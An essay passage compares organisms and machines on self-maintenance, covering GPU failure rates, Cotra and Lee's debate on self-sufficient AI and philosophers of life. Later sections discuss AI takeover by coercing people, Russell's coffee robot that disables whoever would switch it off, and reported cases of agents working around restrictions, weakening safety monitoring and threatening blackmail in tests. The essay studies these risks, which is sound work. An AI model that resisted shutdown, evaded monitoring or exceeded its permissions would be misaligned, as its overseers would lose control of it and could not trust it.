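| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 30,000 |

At these rates, a single GPU would run for three to six years between failures. Large clusters fail often only because they have so many GPUs.

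Many of these failures do no lasting damage, and restarting the job on the same hardware is enough. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies, in which this worked for 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance and for 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. So the share that need a repair or a new part varies a lot.

Estimates of how many GPUs fail each year differ too. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* estimates about 9% a year from the Llama 3 training run, which had 148 GPU failures and 72 GPU memory failures. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes 30% a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. Titan started up in 2012 and many of its early GPUs failed sooner than expected, so 30% may be too high for newer chips.

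If nobody replaced failed chips, the number still working would fall exponentially, like the proteins of a mouse that has stopped making new ones. At a failure rate of 9% a year, half the GPUs would have failed after 7.7 years, and 41% would still work after ten. At 30% a year, half would have failed after 2.3 years, and only 5% would still work after ten. In practice, the power would probably fail long before that. Computers need replacement parts far less often than animals do, but they still need them in the long run.

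### Swapping parts is not the same as making them

Software already handles most failures during AI training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions to Llama 3's training run, including planned ones, of which only three needed significant manual work. Typically, a program detects the faulty server, removes it from the job and restarts training on the working servers from the last saved copy of the model.

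At 100,000 GPUs, this restart takes about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, training would run for only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into groups that can keep training while one of them recovers, which raised that share to 80%.

Some faults still need people. In an earlier Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including cases where a chip produced wrong results without reporting a fault. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. Lablup found that automatic restarts eventually got training going again in 4 of 12 cases (33%), compared with 12.5% for manual recovery, but 12 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

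All this automation depends on a supply of working hardware. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates how many spare servers a cluster of a million GPUs would need if 20 servers failed every hour and each took a day to replace:

20 per hour × 24 hours = 480 spares

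The 480 spares are only about 0.4% of the cluster's 125,000 servers, so Epoch AI is right that failures need not limit the size of training runs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that a much larger reserve is needed, 5–20%, based on two and a half years of errors on a real system. Both estimates assume that replacements keep coming. If they stopped, the 480 spares would last one day, and then the cluster would shrink.

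A data centre is therefore in much the same position as the Truss Link robots. It can replace a failed module with a working one, but it can't make modules. They come from chip fabrication plants, which need silicon wafers, etching machines and very pure quartz from specialised mines, and people work at every stage of this process.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as the milestone at which AI would no longer need these people. It means a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and maintain that industry. In NASA's terms, the whole system would need complete closure of matter, energy and information.

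Cotra says the AIs would have to fight entropy continuously, "like our own bodies do". To avoid shutting down, they would have to maintain power stations, buildings and chips. They could make some more copies of themselves by using their existing chips more efficiently, but further growth would require new mines, factories and power stations. Over time, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with pollution from their own industry.

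The milestone depends on what people have built as well as what AI can do. An AI that could run a power station would not be self-sufficient if humans were still running all the power stations when the humans died, unless it could take over in time. Cotra doesn't expect a long gap between ability and use, because AI companies and chip makers would compete to automate their own production. But she expects an ambiguous period in which humans still do scattered tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

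Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks it is much further away. In their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

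### Robot hands and robot numbers

Lee's first doubt is about robots' hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. He thinks robots are nowhere near this, even though they can walk and dance. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that robots might make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, just as self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes by adding lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

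Cotra agrees that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but suspects the main problem is their brains. If so, better AI could make the existing bodies much more useful. Neither claims to know who is right. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Poor hands therefore seem more likely to add expense and delay than to be a permanent barrier.

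The number of robots matters as well. Cotra asked whether a clear trend of production doubling every year would be worth extrapolating. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year, which is within the range she mentions for current production. After n years of doubling, the total is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

or about 10 million after ten years. Cotra says an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so this might be enough. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion robots, which would take 13 to 17 years. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how large the physical economy behind AI has to be, and neither offers a detailed estimate.

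### Repairs and the last few per cent

The calculation also assumes that no robot wears out. Lee thinks robots compare worst with people on durability. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If ten million robots each broke down once a week, they would need about 520 million repairs a year. Robots would have to do the repairs and make the spare parts. If maintaining a robot took more robot labour than it provided, the population would shrink, just as an animal loses weight when its tissues break down faster than it can rebuild them.

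Lee's evidence comes from simpler machines, Starship's delivery robots. He wrote an article about them six years before the debate, when they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back, though he says he can't be sure. One company is weak evidence about robots in general, but its experience shows that a robot can work well and still spread slowly.

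Lee also doubts that businesses would ever have a reason to remove people completely. He says that for most tasks, a specialised robot that does 90% or more of the work is cheaper than a humanoid, and a person can carry parts to it or fix it. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire someone for the rest.

The NASA study supports Lee here. It found that importing the last 5–10% could be cheaper than making it, and the same may be true of human labour. A company that wants profits has no reason to pay for complete independence from people. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would fill many of the gaps together, without needing a special machine for each remaining task, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. This only works if the robots are cheap and durable enough, which Lee doubts.

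### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip plants running again. He points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that thousands of workers have but haven't put into words, such as which settings a particular machine needs.

Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, so AI systems would already have the knowledge. Cotra added that more capable AI might rediscover it from textbooks and experiments, badly at first and then better. Lee questioned how profitable automation would be, since a chip plant without staff might not run much faster. Cotra and Collier answered that chip makers can't expand fast enough to meet demand, partly because they lack trained workers.

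The first reply seems stronger for chip plants than for the rest of the supply chain. Lee's thought experiment is about restarting an industry after its experts have gone. If AI had already been running the chip plants for years, nothing would need restarting. But as Collier pointed out, the industry depends on thousands of other products, and for many of them, automating the work is less profitable. Cotra has to rely on her second reply and on general-purpose robots for those products.

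### Machines that are more like organisms

Lee suggests that steel and plastic may be the wrong materials for some of these jobs. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy efficient as a bird. No ordinary manufacturing method produces a finger that heals after a cut. If robots need abilities like these, engineers may have to develop a different technology, which could take decades.

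Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. Very intelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research to invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. AI could then become self-sufficient without millions of humanoid robots. In her January post, she imagines microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

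Bacteria prove that such things can exist, since many of them build all their own parts from sugar and a few salts. They also avoid the problem of scale, because a bacterium does with a few thousand kinds of molecule what human industry does with mines and factories across the world. Nobody knows how long it would take to design something comparable that could also run an AI. Xenobots don't help much with that question, because their makers started with cells that already worked. Cotra says it is hard to put a very low upper limit on the probability of this route, which is fair, but that is far from a reason to expect it within ten years.

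### Holding power while still needing people

Cotra uses self-sufficiency to think about AI takeover because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. But she doesn't think AIs would have to be self-sufficient to take control. She finds it plausible that they could hold power securely while coercing or manipulating people into doing essential physical work.

Lee accepts that an AI could in theory make all the high-level decisions in a society a decade or more before robots can do everything, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. He doesn't think people would put up with it.

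Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the AI would need. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might eventually be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are spread around the world, such as climbing telephone poles or working at a mine in Chile. Cotra says the number matters because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the AI going. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

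## Is there one scale from machine to life?

A data centre depends on engineers and chip factories, a parasite on its host's cells, and a person on plants and bacteria. Because dependence comes in degrees, one could place machines, viruses, parasites and free-living organisms on a single scale and conclude that they differ only in how dependent they are. The biologist Michael Levin, who helped to make the xenobots, comes close to this view.

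### Levin's case against "living things are not machines"

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, a March 2025 essay, Levin argues that the slogan "living things are not machines" holds back research. He thinks the opposite slogan is "equally wrong". He also counts himself among the organicists, who hold that mechanism alone can't account for organisms, and he includes Rosen, Maturana and Varela in that tradition.

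Levin complains that people who use the slogan rarely say whether they mean the machines of the twentieth century, today's machines or everything that engineers could ever build. When he presses them, some retreat to the claim that the machines made so far are nothing like life. Levin largely agrees, but expects that claim to have "a very short shelf-life". His complaint is fair and applies to Nicholson, who moves between present machines and all possible ones. Levin also asks why mutation and selection should produce something that engineers can't, since engineers can use the same trial and error and add design. Nicholson at least has an answer, because he accepts that a cell built from scratch would have purposes of its own.

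Levin next objects that some beings are partly living and partly built, such as cyborgs and hybrots (robots controlled by living nerve cells). He asks whether something made of half human cells and half circuitry is a machine or alive, and thinks the question has no answer if nothing can be both. Bongard and Levin (2021) had already argued in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* that such hybrids break down the division and that "machine" needs a new definition.

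Defenders of the division can classify some hybrids. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) puts Nasuto and Bishop's "zombie mouse", an imaginary mouse that avoids predators and looks for food like a real one but has no inner life, in the same category as an ordinary robot, because in both cases the organisation that produces the behaviour comes from outside. On this view, the category depends on where a system's organisation comes from, regardless of what the system is made of.

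Xenobots are harder to classify this way, because researchers shape them but the frog cells also organise themselves. López-Díaz and Gershenson call them candidate "neomachines" and ask which parts of a xenobot's organisation people engineered, which its cells produced and which its own activity has changed. Asking this seems better than giving the whole xenobot one label.

Levin's most radical claim is that to call something a machine is to propose a set of tools for dealing with it, not to describe what it is. Treating a body as a mechanical device works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist, and Levin sees no need to decide which of them is right about the body.

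But whether a tool works depends on what the system does. A surgeon who pins a broken leg treats bone as a mechanical part, and the operation succeeds because bone cells then rebuild the break. A pinned table leg never heals. Living bone makes its own replacement material whatever tools people use on it, so a dispute about self-production is not just about tools.

### The spectrum of persuadability

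Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, arranges systems by the best way to change their behaviour, and marks four points on the resulting spectrum:

- A clock has to be rewired or rebuilt, by someone who knows in detail how it works.
- A thermostat has a goal that people can reset, without knowing how it will reach the new temperature.
- An animal learns from rewards and punishments, and its trainer needn't know how its brain stores the lesson.
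- A person can change course after hearing a good argument.

Researchers find a system's place on the scale by experiment. The right place is the one whose methods let them best predict and control the system with the least effort and knowledge. If they place a thermostat too high, they will credit it with hopes and dreams, which doesn't help to control it. Someone who places a dog too low will try to change its behaviour by adjusting its nerve cells one by one, when rewarding it with a biscuit would take less effort.

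This is a useful guide to dealing with unfamiliar systems, but it doesn't measure how alive they are. People can change what a language model does by giving it reasons in ordinary English, but they need water, light or shears to change what an oak does. The model may therefore belong nearer to people than the oak does by Levin's test, even though the oak grows its own leaves and the model builds none of its hardware. Levin might not mind this, since he says in the Thought Economics interview *Michael Levin* that he is "not especially excited" about separating the living from the non-living.

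Even minds may not fit on a single scale. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, compare agents by their "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the goals they can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise food prices in the next century. But Pezzulo and Levin say the cone's dimensions don't have to increase together. A honeybee can navigate over a large area while having little grasp of the distant past or future.

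### Why Dupré expects no definition of life

The philosopher John Dupré also distrusts sharp categories, but for different reasons. Dupré (2025), in *The Meaning of 'Life'*, argues that every living thing is a process, as he and Guttinger had argued about viruses. He gives three reasons for seeing life this way:

- Organisms stay far from equilibrium only through constant activity.
- They have life cycles. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are the same animal, whereas a computer rebuilt as a sculpture is no longer a computer. Dupré thinks the stages of a life belong together because each causes the next, and not because they share some essential property.
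- They are entangled with other organisms. A lichen consists of a fungus and photosynthetic microbes. It makes sense to count them separately when studying their evolution, and together when studying how the lichen works.

Dupré illustrates the first reason with a dog, which he says would be "a deep-frozen dead dog" if nothing at all were happening inside it. This is true of dogs but not of all animals, since a tardigrade revived after researchers cooled it to almost absolute zero.

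Dupré expects no strict definition of life, partly because people disagree about what it should cover and partly because living things are so varied that any property they all share is likely to be too abstract to be informative. His example is the physicist Sara Imari Walker's proposal that a thing is alive if its assembly index is above 15. The index is roughly the number of steps needed to build the thing from smaller pieces. Both people and smartphones pass this test. Dupré remarks that explorers who found complex objects on another planet would still want to know whether these were the remains of its inhabitants or their rubbish.

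Dupré doubts that calling a virus alive adds anything once biologists know what it does. He would rather ask whether robots and aliens are conscious, sentient or intelligent. This is good advice about the word "alive", but it doesn't settle how organisms differ from machines. We can compare them without defining life. For example, a bacterium builds its own ribosomes, but a smartphone doesn't build its own chips.

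### Where lineage and metabolism meet

In *Varieties of Living Things*, Dupré and O'Malley (2009) try to say something general about life without defining it. Some accounts of life emphasise reproduction and others metabolism, but Dupré and O'Malley point out that the things that reproduce as a line of descent are often not the things that metabolise as a whole. Human digestion, for example, involves human cells and many kinds of bacteria, each with its own ancestry. They conclude that life arises where members of different lineages take part in metabolism, usually in collaboration.

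On this account, a virus is alive while it is active in a cell, and a virion has only the potential for life. The same goes for the inert form of *Chlamydia*, and perhaps for many seeds and spores. Viruses can't reproduce on their own, but on this view that doesn't disqualify them, because many undisputed organisms can't either. *Wolbachia* bacteria, for instance, live in insects and control much of their hosts' reproduction, in some cases by turning males into females.

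*Mycoplasma* has its own ribosomes and no known virus does. This is a clear ground for a sharp line between viruses and symbionts such as *Mycoplasma*, though Dupré and O'Malley see none. Their account also becomes very broad if read loosely. They say lineages may be involved in metabolism "directly or indirectly", so a computer program that people copy could fit, because it depends indirectly on their metabolism. Dupré now says the formula was never meant as a definition. Some ocean bacteria seem to live without partners, and he wouldn't think less of an alien species that did the same.

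### Do intermediate cases show that there is no difference in kind?

Levin and Dupré both emphasize gradual change. Pezzulo and Levin say that no step in an embryo's growth suddenly turns chemistry into a mind. Dupré and O'Malley argue that if nothing but cells can be alive, life must have begun in a single leap, which they find hard to accept.

Development from a fertilised egg and the origin of life may well both be gradual, but neither series includes a machine, and neither does the series from free-living bacteria to mitochondria. A fertilised egg is already a living cell, and the origin of life connects cells with simpler chemistry.

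Hybrids include machines, but many hybrids are mixtures of living and mechanical parts. The body of a person with a pacemaker can heal, but the pacemaker can't, and a surgeon has to replace it when its battery runs down. Similarly, someone can turn a jar of salt into a jar of sugar one grain at a time without any grain being halfway between the two.

The comparison with salt is limited because self-production belongs to a whole system. If surgeons could replace a person's organs one by one with manufactured parts, the body's share of its own upkeep would fall gradually from nearly all to none. That would be a real series from organism to machine if the person survived every step. In *The Cyborg Myth*, a paper he discusses in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger denies that such a replacement could be seamless. Nobody has come close to trying it, so cyborgs are weak evidence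 for either side.

Another reply is that fuzzy boundaries are harmless. *Life's mechanism* (2020) points out that grey wolves are very like dogs, but we can still define "dog" in a way that excludes them and lets us classify most animals with confidence. This shows that "organism" and "machine" can be useful words even if some cases are doubtful. It doesn't show that organisms and machines differ in kind, because dogs descend from wolves by small steps.

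Even a complete series from machines to organisms would not show that organisms are machines, since it would give us just as much reason to call machines a kind of organism. The philosopher Robert Hanna raises a related objection in Against Professional Philosophy's *Organic Systems, Mechanical Systems, The Dependency of The Mechanical on The Organic* (2024). He accepts most of what Bongard and Levin say but thinks their mechanist conclusion doesn't follow. Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) instead treats mechanisms as parts of wider living processes.

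Material closure is the best series for Levin's purpose, though he doesn't use it. It runs from zero for the Truss Link robots to 100% for a factory that makes all its own parts. If such a factory is possible, as NASA's team thought, an ordinary machine could become one through small improvements, and self-production is not a difference in kind. So far, though, machines in the upper part of this series exist only as designs.

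Small steps can still have large effects. Suppose that each robot in a population builds an average of m new robots before it fails. After n generations, a population that began with N₀ robots has

N = N₀ · mⁿ

A difference of degree can matter as much in practice as a difference in kind. Starting with 10,000 robots and m = 0.99, the expected number after 1,000 generations is less than one. With m = 1.01, it is about 210 million. The robots might look almost identical in a workshop, but the first population dies out without outside help, while the second grows until something stops it.

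### Ten cases, five orders

If the cases did lie on one scale, they should come in roughly the same order whichever feature is used to rank them. Here the infected cell is a free-living bacterium in which a phage is multiplying:

| Case | Makes its own parts | Is copied | Varies heritably | Needs a host | Can be stopped and restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | No | No, people build each one from a design | No | No, but it needs makers | Yes |
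| Flame | No | Yes, it can light another | No | No | No, only relit |
| Virion | No | Yes, by a cell | Yes | Yes | Yes, it is idle until it meets a cell |
| Infected cell | Yes, until the phage kills it | The phage is, the cell usually is not | The phage does | No | Depends on the cell |
| Sukunaarchaeum | Its proteins, apparently, from supplied materials | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Unknown |
| *Rickettsia* | Nearly all its proteins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by deep-freezing |
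| Dried tardigrade | Not while dry | Not while dry | Its lineage does | No | Yes |
| Free-living bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some can, as spores |
| Self-copying program | No | Yes, by a computer | Only if copying is imperfect | Yes, a computer | Yes |
| AI data centre with its staff | No, staff fit bought parts | Its software is, people build the rest | Mostly by human design | No, but it needs outside industry | The computers can, the staff cannot |

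The virion ranks at the bottom of the first column with the clock, but in the third it ranks with the free-living bacterium. A flame ranks high in the second column because it can light another flame. It ranks lower in the third because its heat and colour depend on the fuel and air, not on the flame that lit it. In the last column, the flame is the least like a machine, and the dried tardigrade ranks beside the clock.

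Someone could try to combine the columns into one score. Take three of them, and give a system a points for making its own parts, b for heritable variation and c for needing no host. Then

*Rickettsia* = a + b

dried tardigrade = b + c

*Rickettsia* scores higher than the tardigrade if a is larger than c, and lower if c is larger. Biology doesn't set these weights, so the order depends on what the scorer values. If the score includes what the tardigrade will do when wet, it overtakes *Rickettsia*, but then the scale ranks abilities instead of present activity.

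Life can come in degrees without fitting on a single scale. Malaterre and Chartier (2019), in *Beyond categorical definitions of life*, used text-mining on more than 30,000 scientific articles to defend the view that life is a matter of degree. Malaterre (2010), in *Lifeness signatures and the roots of the tree of life*, had argued that the living gradually merges into the non-living along several functional dimensions. A profile that describes each feature separately can show these degrees without adding up features that have no common unit.

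The entry for the data centre also depends on where we draw its boundary. If we leave out the staff, the data centre needs people to fit new parts, much as a symbiont needs its host. If we include them, the system can fit its own parts, though it still has to buy its chips. It also then contains human bodies, which make their own parts and can't be switched off and restarted. This is the problem Dupré raises about the lichen, and here too the choice of boundary depends on the question.

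Some of the cases can be ordered by how much they need from outside. A free-living bacterium needs the least, followed by *Rickettsia*, Sukunaarchaeum and a virion, which is the only one that needs a cell's ribosomes. All four can evolve, but each does less than the one before it towards making the next generation.

That line leads towards a bare set of instructions that something else copies, such as a viroid, and not towards the clock, which has no heredity. A self-copying program that makes occasional errors has almost the same entries as a virion, so it belongs near that end too. Parasites such as *Rickettsia* are organisms that have come to rely on a host for part of their chemistry, and viruses are evolving instructions that rely on a host for nearly all of it, so neither is a halfway stage between a bacterium and a clock.

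## Does lacking a metabolism keep AI from becoming a threat?

A language model makes none of its own chips and does nothing to keep its data centre running. Some philosophers and scientists infer from this that AI could never turn against people on its own account. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is a threat in its own right, and not just a tool in dangerous hands, only if it has ends of its own.
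2. Only a system that has to maintain itself, as organisms do through metabolism, has ends of its own.
3. AI systems do not maintain themselves.
4. AI is therefore dangerous only because of what people do with it.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made this case to a wide audience in *Robot says* (2018), writing that nothing matters to AI systems because computers can't have needs, cravings or desires. The Conscious Entities blog post *meh bots* (2018) agreed that no existing computer had anything like human motives, but objected that she hadn't explained why computers could never have them.

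Harvey (2024), in *Artificial Life*, reviews a century of AI and finds that engineers have overwhelmingly built tools for human use that have no motivations of their own. He concludes that if robots ever seem to be taking over, only human users will be to blame, since "the robots could not care less". Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside supports the same conclusion.

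### Why an organism has ends and a language model may not

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the fullest defence of the argument. Like Nicholson, he thinks that things can be good or bad for an organism because it has to keep itself going. He adds that natural selection gave organisms quick ways to tell good from bad. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids swallowing the poison. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting a harmful action before it kills the animal.

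Heylighen finds nothing like this in AI. If the electricity failed, a model would stop and would not try to restore it. The data centre's staff and equipment maintain the power supply, and it plays no part in the model's decisions. Developers and customers select models for usefulness, so he expects the models to be submissive rather than domineering. But their submissiveness worries him, because chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions.

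The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had made a similar argument in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They said people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. AI never went through natural selection, so it didn't need to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun expected serious harm from AI weapons and lost jobs, but thought only people would be to blame for it.

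Heylighen argues that AI is not a threat because it lacks both a metabolism and a history of natural selection, while Zador and LeCun rely on the lack of natural selection alone. A system can have one without the other. A cell that chemists built from scratch would have a metabolism despite never having evolved, and the parasites in Ray's Tierra evolved and exploited their neighbours without having one. So if the absence of natural selection is what makes AI safe, it would stop being safe once people let it evolve freely, even if it had no body to maintain.

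### Harm without wanting anything

The smallpox virus killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Its virions have no metabolism, and the virus had no ends in the sense the argument requires. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves an online discussion among AI researchers in which LeCun made much the same point, remarking that a virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.

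A defender could answer that smallpox was never a threat "in its own right" because it wanted nothing. The argument's conclusion would then offer little reassurance, since AI could still be as dangerous as smallpox.

Smallpox is a counterexample to the claim that only things with ends of their own can do great harm that nobody intended. It does not show that AI is dangerous. The virus did harm because it made copies of itself, and natural selection favoured the variants that spread best. A language model that answers questions in a data centre neither copies itself nor evolves by natural selection.

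AI also needs people to run power stations and chip plants, but parasites show that this kind of dependence can give people little protection. *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, cannot complete its life cycle without humans and mosquitoes, yet malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can favour a parasite that spreads quickly even if many hosts die. An AI that could plan would have a reason to keep people alive until AI became self-sufficient, but Cotra suggests that it might coerce them into working for it.

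### Feeling and doing

"Could not care less" can mean that a robot has no feelings, or that it doesn't pursue anything. Metabolism may well matter for feelings. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on being alive, though he doesn't think life has to be carbon-based. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

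But Seth also distinguishes consciousness, which is whether it feels like anything to be a system, from intelligence, which is what the system can do. He thinks a system could in principle have either without the other. If he is right about life, AI's lack of a metabolism is a reason to doubt that it has experiences, but not that it can carry out a harmful plan.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) uses metabolism to contrast an organism, whose drive to maintain itself is part of its physical make-up, with an AI model, which is a pattern imposed on silicon that has no such drive. This contrast is relevant to whether unplugging a machine would wrong it. Whether the machine would resist is a separate question that depends on what its calculations lead it to do.

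To study danger, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore defines agency by behaviour. A chess program has agency if it reliably steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, whether or not it wants to win. This leaves only the argument's claim that a goal from outside won't lead a system to protect itself.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, argued that an AI will often try to preserve itself. Bostrom called the underlying idea instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that some things are useful for almost any final goal in almost any situation, so a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. These include staying in existence, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing one's goals.

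In the online discussion with LeCun, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables that person first. Say the coffee is worth 1, the chance of being switched off is p, and the designers have attached a penalty c to pressing the button. The robot's expected scores are

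leave the person alone: 1 − p

press the button: 1 − c

The robot has no survival instinct or wish for power, but it presses the button whenever the penalty for doing so, c, is less than the chance of being switched off, p. Russell's version has no penalty, so any chance of being switched off is enough.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in its own survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, so people can switch it off then. He also said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a penalty for hurting people, just as carmakers would be to leave out the brakes. With a 1% chance of being switched off, he said, a penalty of 0.02 would be enough. Zador added that attacking people is a risky way to get coffee, since they might retaliate. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not an answer anyone would expect.

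LeCun's point about the coffee works only for jobs that finish. In open-ended ones, such as keeping a website online or making as much money as possible, there is always more to do. Russell answered the point about penalties by saying that designers can't foresee every harm they ought to penalise. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his own employer, used to maximise clicks and had since stopped, and Russell said this proved that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective.

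Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought LeCun and Zador differed from Russell mostly over how much risk to accept. He suggested that they might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given what was at stake.

By this stage nobody was relying on the robot's lack of a metabolism. Zador and LeCun say in their article that AI won't protect itself because it never evolved a survival instinct. In the discussion, LeCun mainly argued that engineers could easily prevent dangerous self-protection. That may be true, but it depends on the engineers' skill, not on what distinguishes organisms from machines.

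### How far does instrumental convergence go?

Russell's robot proves that a goal from outside can produce self-protection, not that it usually will. Tarsney tested the general claim mathematically, by asking what an agent would do if its goals were random. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, the agent prefers to stay on in

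9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

of cases. Tarsney concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals.

But he also finds that many options can't be ranked by how much power they give unless one knows what the agent wants. A laboratory might give more power than a large bank account to an agent with one goal, and less to an agent with another. Predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-total power. Other philosophers are more sceptical. Tarsney reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but not that power is one of them, and that David Thorstad thinks the existing mathematical proofs don't support worries about catastrophe.

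Nobody gives AI random goals, either. Heylighen objects that language models aren't built to maximise anything. They pick steps that seem plausible given human writing, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design the most productive possible paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh as a raw material. On this point he disagrees with Zador and LeCun, who say intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

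Heylighen adds that an agent bent on removing every obstacle to its goal would never finish thinking. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns has

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more possibilities than a chessboard. He concludes that anything as broad as "eliminate all obstacles" is uncomputable, however intelligent the agent.

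This shows that no agent can find the perfect plan, but chess programs beat every human without searching every possible sequence of moves. An agent only needs to notice the obstacle in front of it, such as a permission it lacks, and find a way round it. It doesn't need a list of every possible obstacle. Language models are good at this because, as Heylighen himself explains, they go straight to the steps that look relevant.

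### Agents that worked around restrictions

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into real computer systems during safety tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic's models did so in cybersecurity tests before release, after a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. This is weak evidence about the models' goals, because the tests were about cybersecurity and human error gave the models internet access.

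Cases in which agents worked around a restriction are more informative. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly because it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That month, OpenAI described agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic offered one interpretation of such behaviour, writing that it did not believe its model Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, but that the model had shown a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since the agent takes the unwanted step as a way of doing a task that a person gave it.

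These cases don't show that the agents had goals of their own. An agent that kept pursuing the same goal across unrelated tasks, even when this hurt its performance, would be better evidence. Some case studies Anthropic published in 2026 come closer, because they describe models that went against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Even then, the models could have picked up the motivation from their training text.

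Training text seems to explain why Claude threatened blackmail in earlier tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic's view that the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says that newer models no longer do this. If its explanation is right, a model can acquire self-protective behaviour from human writing, without a body or natural selection. Heylighen is right that models absorb values from text, but that text includes many stories about machines that fight back.

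The disclosures also bear on Harvey's claim that the blame lies with users. People were responsible, since they built the models, ran the tests and decided what the agents could reach, but they were mostly developers and hadn't asked for what happened. Screening users for bad intentions would not have prevented it.

### Six agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave language-model agents a reason to keep themselves going. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. Two used versions of Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model on a local computer.

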